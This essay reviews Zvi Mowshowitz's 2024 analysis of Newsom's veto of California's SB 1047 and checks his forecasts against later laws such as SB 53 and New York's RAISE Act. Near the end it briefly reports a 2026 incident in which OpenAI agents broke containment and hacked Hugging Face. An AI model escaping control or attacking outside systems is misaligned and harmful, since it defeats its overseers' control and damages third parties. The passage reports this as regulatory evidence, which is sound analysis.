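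Newsom may not have needed much persuading. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), a Politico article, called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. He had twice vetoed bills to require human operators in self-driving trucks, and California depends heavily on income tax from people who work in technology. But he sometimes went against the industry. In the same month, he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, which a trade group representing Meta and Google had opposed.

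The evidence for presidential ambition is thinner. White and Korte quote Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, as saying that it is scary to anger technology donors if you might run for president within eight years. That could motivate a politician to veto such a bill, but nobody has shown that it motivated Newsom. White and Korte also report that many people saw Pelosi's opposition as a move against Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have to compete with her daughter for it. Mowshowitz mentioned speculation of this kind and said that nobody could know.

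Mowshowitz's first explanation, that Newsom was worried about the industry, is the best supported, because Newsom expressed that worry publicly for months. Lobbying probably strengthened the worry. Newsom's complaint about small models still looks like an excuse, especially since he signed SB 53, another law aimed at the largest models, a year later.

### The poll

Ball suggested that Newsom had timed the veto for a Sunday when the San Francisco 49ers were playing, so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz found this plausible and cited a poll to explain why. If SB 1047 was popular, Newsom had a reason to prefer a quiet veto. But he also had to decide by the next day, which could also explain the timing.

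The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group whose earlier surveys had found strong support for the bill. Critics had said its questions were slanted, so it worked with Ball, an opponent of the bill, on more neutral wording and put the arguments for and against in random order. This time 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, compared with 59% and 20% earlier, so the lead shrank by only two points. Among Republicans, 53% supported the bill.

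This was a good way to run the poll, and slanted wording probably doesn't explain the earlier results. But most people had probably never thought about the bill before someone asked them. Mowshowitz accepted this objection and Ball's point that a popular bill can still be bad. The poll shows that Newsom went against what voters said they wanted, but not that he would lose votes over it. A few donors were much more likely to remember the veto than several million voters who hadn't heard of the bill.

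### The market test

Mowshowitz also argued that if SB 1047 was a serious threat to AI, shares in AI companies should have risen when its chances of becoming law fell. On 17 September those chances fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, but he could see no sign of this in share prices. Prices also moved little on Monday 30 September, after the veto. He gave most weight to Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all AI developers, and concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the industry.

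Suppose the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 2%. With a 46% chance of its becoming law, the shares should have traded about 0.92% below their value without the bill. When the chance fell to 20%, the discount should have shrunk to 0.4%, so the news should have raised the price by about 0.5%.

In 2024 the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily price changes was roughly 3%, so a rise of 0.5% would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. The table shows the same calculation for larger effects.

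| Loss in Nvidia's value if the bill became law | Rise expected when the odds fell from 46% to 20% | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 17% | 5.6 |

A one-day change usually has to reach about two standard deviations, here 6%, before it can be distinguished from chance. The test can therefore rule out a loss of about a fifth of Nvidia's value or more, but not a loss of 5%, which would have been about $140 billion for a company then worth nearly $3 trillion. Mowshowitz's conclusion holds only if "substantial" means very large.

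He also looked at the wrong day. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024), the interview was due to start at 3 pm in San Francisco, which was 6 pm in New York, two hours after the stock market had closed. Any reaction in normal trading would have come on 18 September, when the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates by half a percentage point. Price moves on the Monday after the veto are just as hard to attribute to it because, as Mowshowitz noted, investors were also worrying about damage to the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply the chip industry.

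Ball thought the veto was obvious to anyone paying attention after Newsom's remark, and that Polymarket's odds adjusted too slowly, perhaps because so few people were trading. Mowshowitz asked why nobody had bet on the veto for an easy profit. If Ball was right and investors gave up on the bill at once, their estimate of its chances fell by the full 46 points. The test then becomes more precise and could rule out a loss of about 12%, provided Nvidia's shares did not move unusually on 18 September.

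Even the weaker version counts against the most extreme predictions, such as the warning in a letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 founders that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". An industry about to collapse would have bought far fewer chips. But many opponents were worried about start-ups and free models, and Nvidia could have kept selling chips to the big companies even if both suffered. Mowshowitz asked his critics to suggest a better market, but there wasn't an obvious one, since most of the start-ups had no publicly traded shares.

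## What Mowshowitz expected next, and what followed

Mowshowitz dismissed Newsom's complaint about small models, but he believed Newsom would keep signing AI bills. He expected the next bills to regulate the wrong thing and to have more effect than those of 2024.

### The forecasts

Mowshowitz thought a better-drafted or lighter bill than SB 1047 was unlikely, and that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting it. He expected California to impose a growing list of duties on people who deploy AI unless it returned to rules based on computation and frontier models. He thought there was still time to avoid this, and perhaps even to pass a better model-based law. He feared that if a catastrophe came first, it would lead to draconian restrictions.

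Mowshowitz thought Newsom might change his mind for several reasons. Voters might start to care more about AI, or an incident or a much stronger model might change the politics. Newsom's advisers might stop favoring use-based rules once they saw some. Newsom might have misunderstood the difference between regulating models and regulating uses, or might come to take existential risk seriously. He might really want a comprehensive bill and work on it in good faith. Some obstacles might also have been specific to 2024, such as politicians not wanting Wiener to have a big win. Almost any change of mind would have fitted this list, so Mowshowitz deserves only modest credit for it.

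He also worried about losing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order on his first day in office. Mowshowitz warned that even minimal transparency would then depend on voluntary commitments, which he thought Meta and other "bad actors" were unlikely to make and honour.

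Of the bills Newsom had already signed, AB 2013 interested Mowshowitz most. It requires developers to name the sources or owners of their training data. Mowshowitz wrote that AI companies were using data they had no rights to and relying on the ambiguity, and that a company would be much easier to sue if it had to admit scraping all of YouTube. He expected empty answers to some of the law's other questions, such as that the data helped the system predict the next word. He assumed that most fine-tuning would count as a substantial modification, so people who adapted open-weight models would also have to post summaries. He thought the law was weak as a safety measure because developers only have to disclose the information when they release the system. xAI sued the state shortly before AB 2013 took effect in January 2026, but its main complaint was about trade secrets.

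### Advice to the bill's supporters

After the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one huge bill that combined SB 1047 with measures for unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Dean Ball begged them not to. In Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that over a hundred members of the actors' union had joined the campaign for SB 1047, and that some of them didn't believe in catastrophic risk. He feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that this might work. But he considered the movement a long-term friend of technological progress that had seen the future coming long before he had, and he hoped that both sides could look for a consensus.

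Mowshowitz said he was "110%" with Ball. He wrote that most people in AI safety were optimists about technology and fairly libertarian, and that the other side would not have such partners forever. Still, he was more willing than Ball to make deals. He could accept stricter rules on deepfakes, voice clones or copyright than he thought ideal if other groups wanted them and safety advocates also got what they needed. He would not back a destructive bill for the damage it would do, which is what opponents had falsely accused SB 1047's supporters of doing. He admitted that this restraint might not help much, since ordinary liberals and conservatives vastly outnumber people like him and could write the bills without them.

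He also pleaded with supporters not to take the question to California's voters, because "nothing is so bad that you have to resort to a ballot proposition". A reader objected that Mowshowitz expected the veto to cripple the AI industry, raise the risk of extinction, or both, and asked how an odd legal route could be worse.

The reader had a point. Mowshowitz was half joking and gave no argument. The best argument for his position is that California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by ballot measure unless the measure allows it, so a badly chosen threshold could have stayed in force for years. The drafters could have avoided this problem by allowing amendments in the measure.

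### The return to model-based rules

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. For the rest of that year no American law required frontier developers to publish a safety plan, as Mowshowitz had warned. He was too pessimistic about Meta, which published a framework for frontier risks in February. But in July Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

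Mowshowitz also misjudged Newsom's experts. He had taken the choice of Fei-Fei Li as a sign that a16z had swayed the governor and that use-based rules were coming. Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes published their group's report in June 2025. They recommended transparency from frontier developers, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside assessment. They also found computation useful as one of several measures for setting thresholds.

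Wiener then rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report, announcing the change on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it a "watered-down bill", designed to carry out independent recommendations without alarming industry critics. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would have preferred federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Ball, who had just left a job as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer there was roughly a 75% chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September.

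Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He said the law protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
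| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Release and shutdown | No release at unreasonable risk; shutdown ability required | No such duties |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care | No new standard of care |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

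Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion spends $200 million on computing for a model and then ignores its own safety plan. Under SB 1047, the state could not have sought large fines until something went wrong or was about to, when a first fine could have been $20 million. Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation immediately. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint in August 2024 that serious fines would come too late, but $1 million is a small sum for such a company.

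SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Developers can redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

Lobbyists had some success against SB 53 too. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after industry pressure. The July version required audits starting in 2030, but the final version did not. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported that late amendments left fewer employees eligible for protection.

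The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. All three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls this the right starting point for a fast-changing technology.

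LawAI, a legal research institute, offers some support for Mowshowitz's high opinion of SB 1047's drafting. In a commentary, it accepts many of the criticisms of SB 1047 and RAISE but argues that both are "far better than the average proposed AI bill", including on the points their critics care about.

### What happened to use-based rules

California passed use-based laws as well. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects from companion chatbots to algorithmic pricing, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). He signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies of any size to adopt a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets injured users sue. He also signed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. State agencies finished two sets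 of AI rules that year, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025). One set applies to hiring software, even at firms with only five employees.

So the list grew and reached the small firms that SB 1047 would have spared, but it has been milder than Mowshowitz feared. *The U.S.’s Biggest State by Population and Economy Passed Four AI Transparency Bills in Less Than One Month* observes that SB 53, SB 243, AB 316 and a labelling law mostly require disclosure and ban no application outright. The hiring rules largely apply existing discrimination law to software. Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict automated decisions about workers and another that would have kept many chatbots away from children. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers further signatures and vetoes in September 2026.

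Use-based regulation has struggled in other states. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, four months before the veto, and later delayed its start from February to June 2026. By October 2026 the law was being fought over in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Texas considered a similar bill but in 2025 passed a much narrower one, which mostly forbids building or using AI with intent to cause particular harms, such as suicide or unlawful discrimination.

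Even the EU, Mowshowitz's main example of where use-based regulation leads, has delayed some of its rules. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. Mowshowitz was probably right that use-based rules are costly, since governments keep postponing or trimming them, but he underestimated how much those costs would deter lawmakers.

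### Washington against the states

In 2024 Mowshowitz worried that states would pass the wrong AI laws, and said little about the chance that Congress would stop them from passing any. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law.

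A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

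GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the suspension applied to laws on AI development. The draft would therefore have threatened SB 53 and RAISE more than rules about chatbots or hiring. For someone with Mowshowitz's views, the draft would have been a good bargain only if the federal audits were strict and lasted longer than the suspension.

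No comprehensive federal AI law has passed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) think this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Federal policy on safety plans and audits still relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, exactly two years after the veto, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from the start of 2026.

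### SB 53 and the warning

| Forecast of October 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill anyone would get | Wrong. SB 53 is lighter |
| Use-based rules would multiply unless California returned to model-based ones | California got both, and the use-based rules are milder than he feared |
| Newsom might come round | He signed SB 53 a year later |
| Without Biden's order, transparency would depend on voluntary commitments | Right for 2025. California has required some since January 2026 |
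| Meta was unlikely to make and honour commitments | Meta has made some; the audits are not due yet |
| Opponents of SB 1047 would regret it | They got a lighter law, and little suggests regret |

The claim that nothing lighter was coming was wrong, because California enacted SB 53 a year later. Mowshowitz could reply that SB 53 is lighter because it does less, but it keeps the part of SB 1047 he considered central. In the veto post, he described SB 1047 as mostly a demand to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it", and SB 53 also requires this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047.

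His larger warning applied only if California did not return to model-based rules. It did return to them, so the worst of what he predicted was never properly tested. Use-based laws passed anyway, which suggests that he was wrong to treat the two approaches as alternatives, since a legislature can easily pass both.

The best evidence in Mowshowitz's favour is an incident that SB 53 did not cover. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, and the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone. Under SB 1047, a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, would have counted as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers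 could have argued over whether the hack raised that risk and whether the model exceeded both thresholds for a covered model, but the state would have had a much stronger case for demanding a report. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Newsom is now reconsidering some of what he vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses also lists two new audit laws. One creates state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other requires auditors to register from 2029. Ball had suggested addressing transparency, whistleblower protection and audits separately, and California has more or less done so, though it has not yet made audits compulsory.

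Cuéllar has since co-written Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), which argues that how California applies SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. In early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the bill passes, Mowshowitz's prediction that opponents would regret rejecting SB 1047 will look much more accurate.

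SB 53 is harder to reconcile with Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered too few models, because it keeps the 10^26-operation threshold and adds a test of company size. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. SB 53 requires the same start-up to publish some basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety plan. Small, specialised models remain outside the law.

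Newsom could say that a narrow scope matters less in a law that only requires disclosure, or that his experts had by then supplied the evidence he wanted. The second defence is reasonable, since he had asked for evidence in his veto message. But the experts did not persuade him to cover small models, and he accepted a law that left them out.
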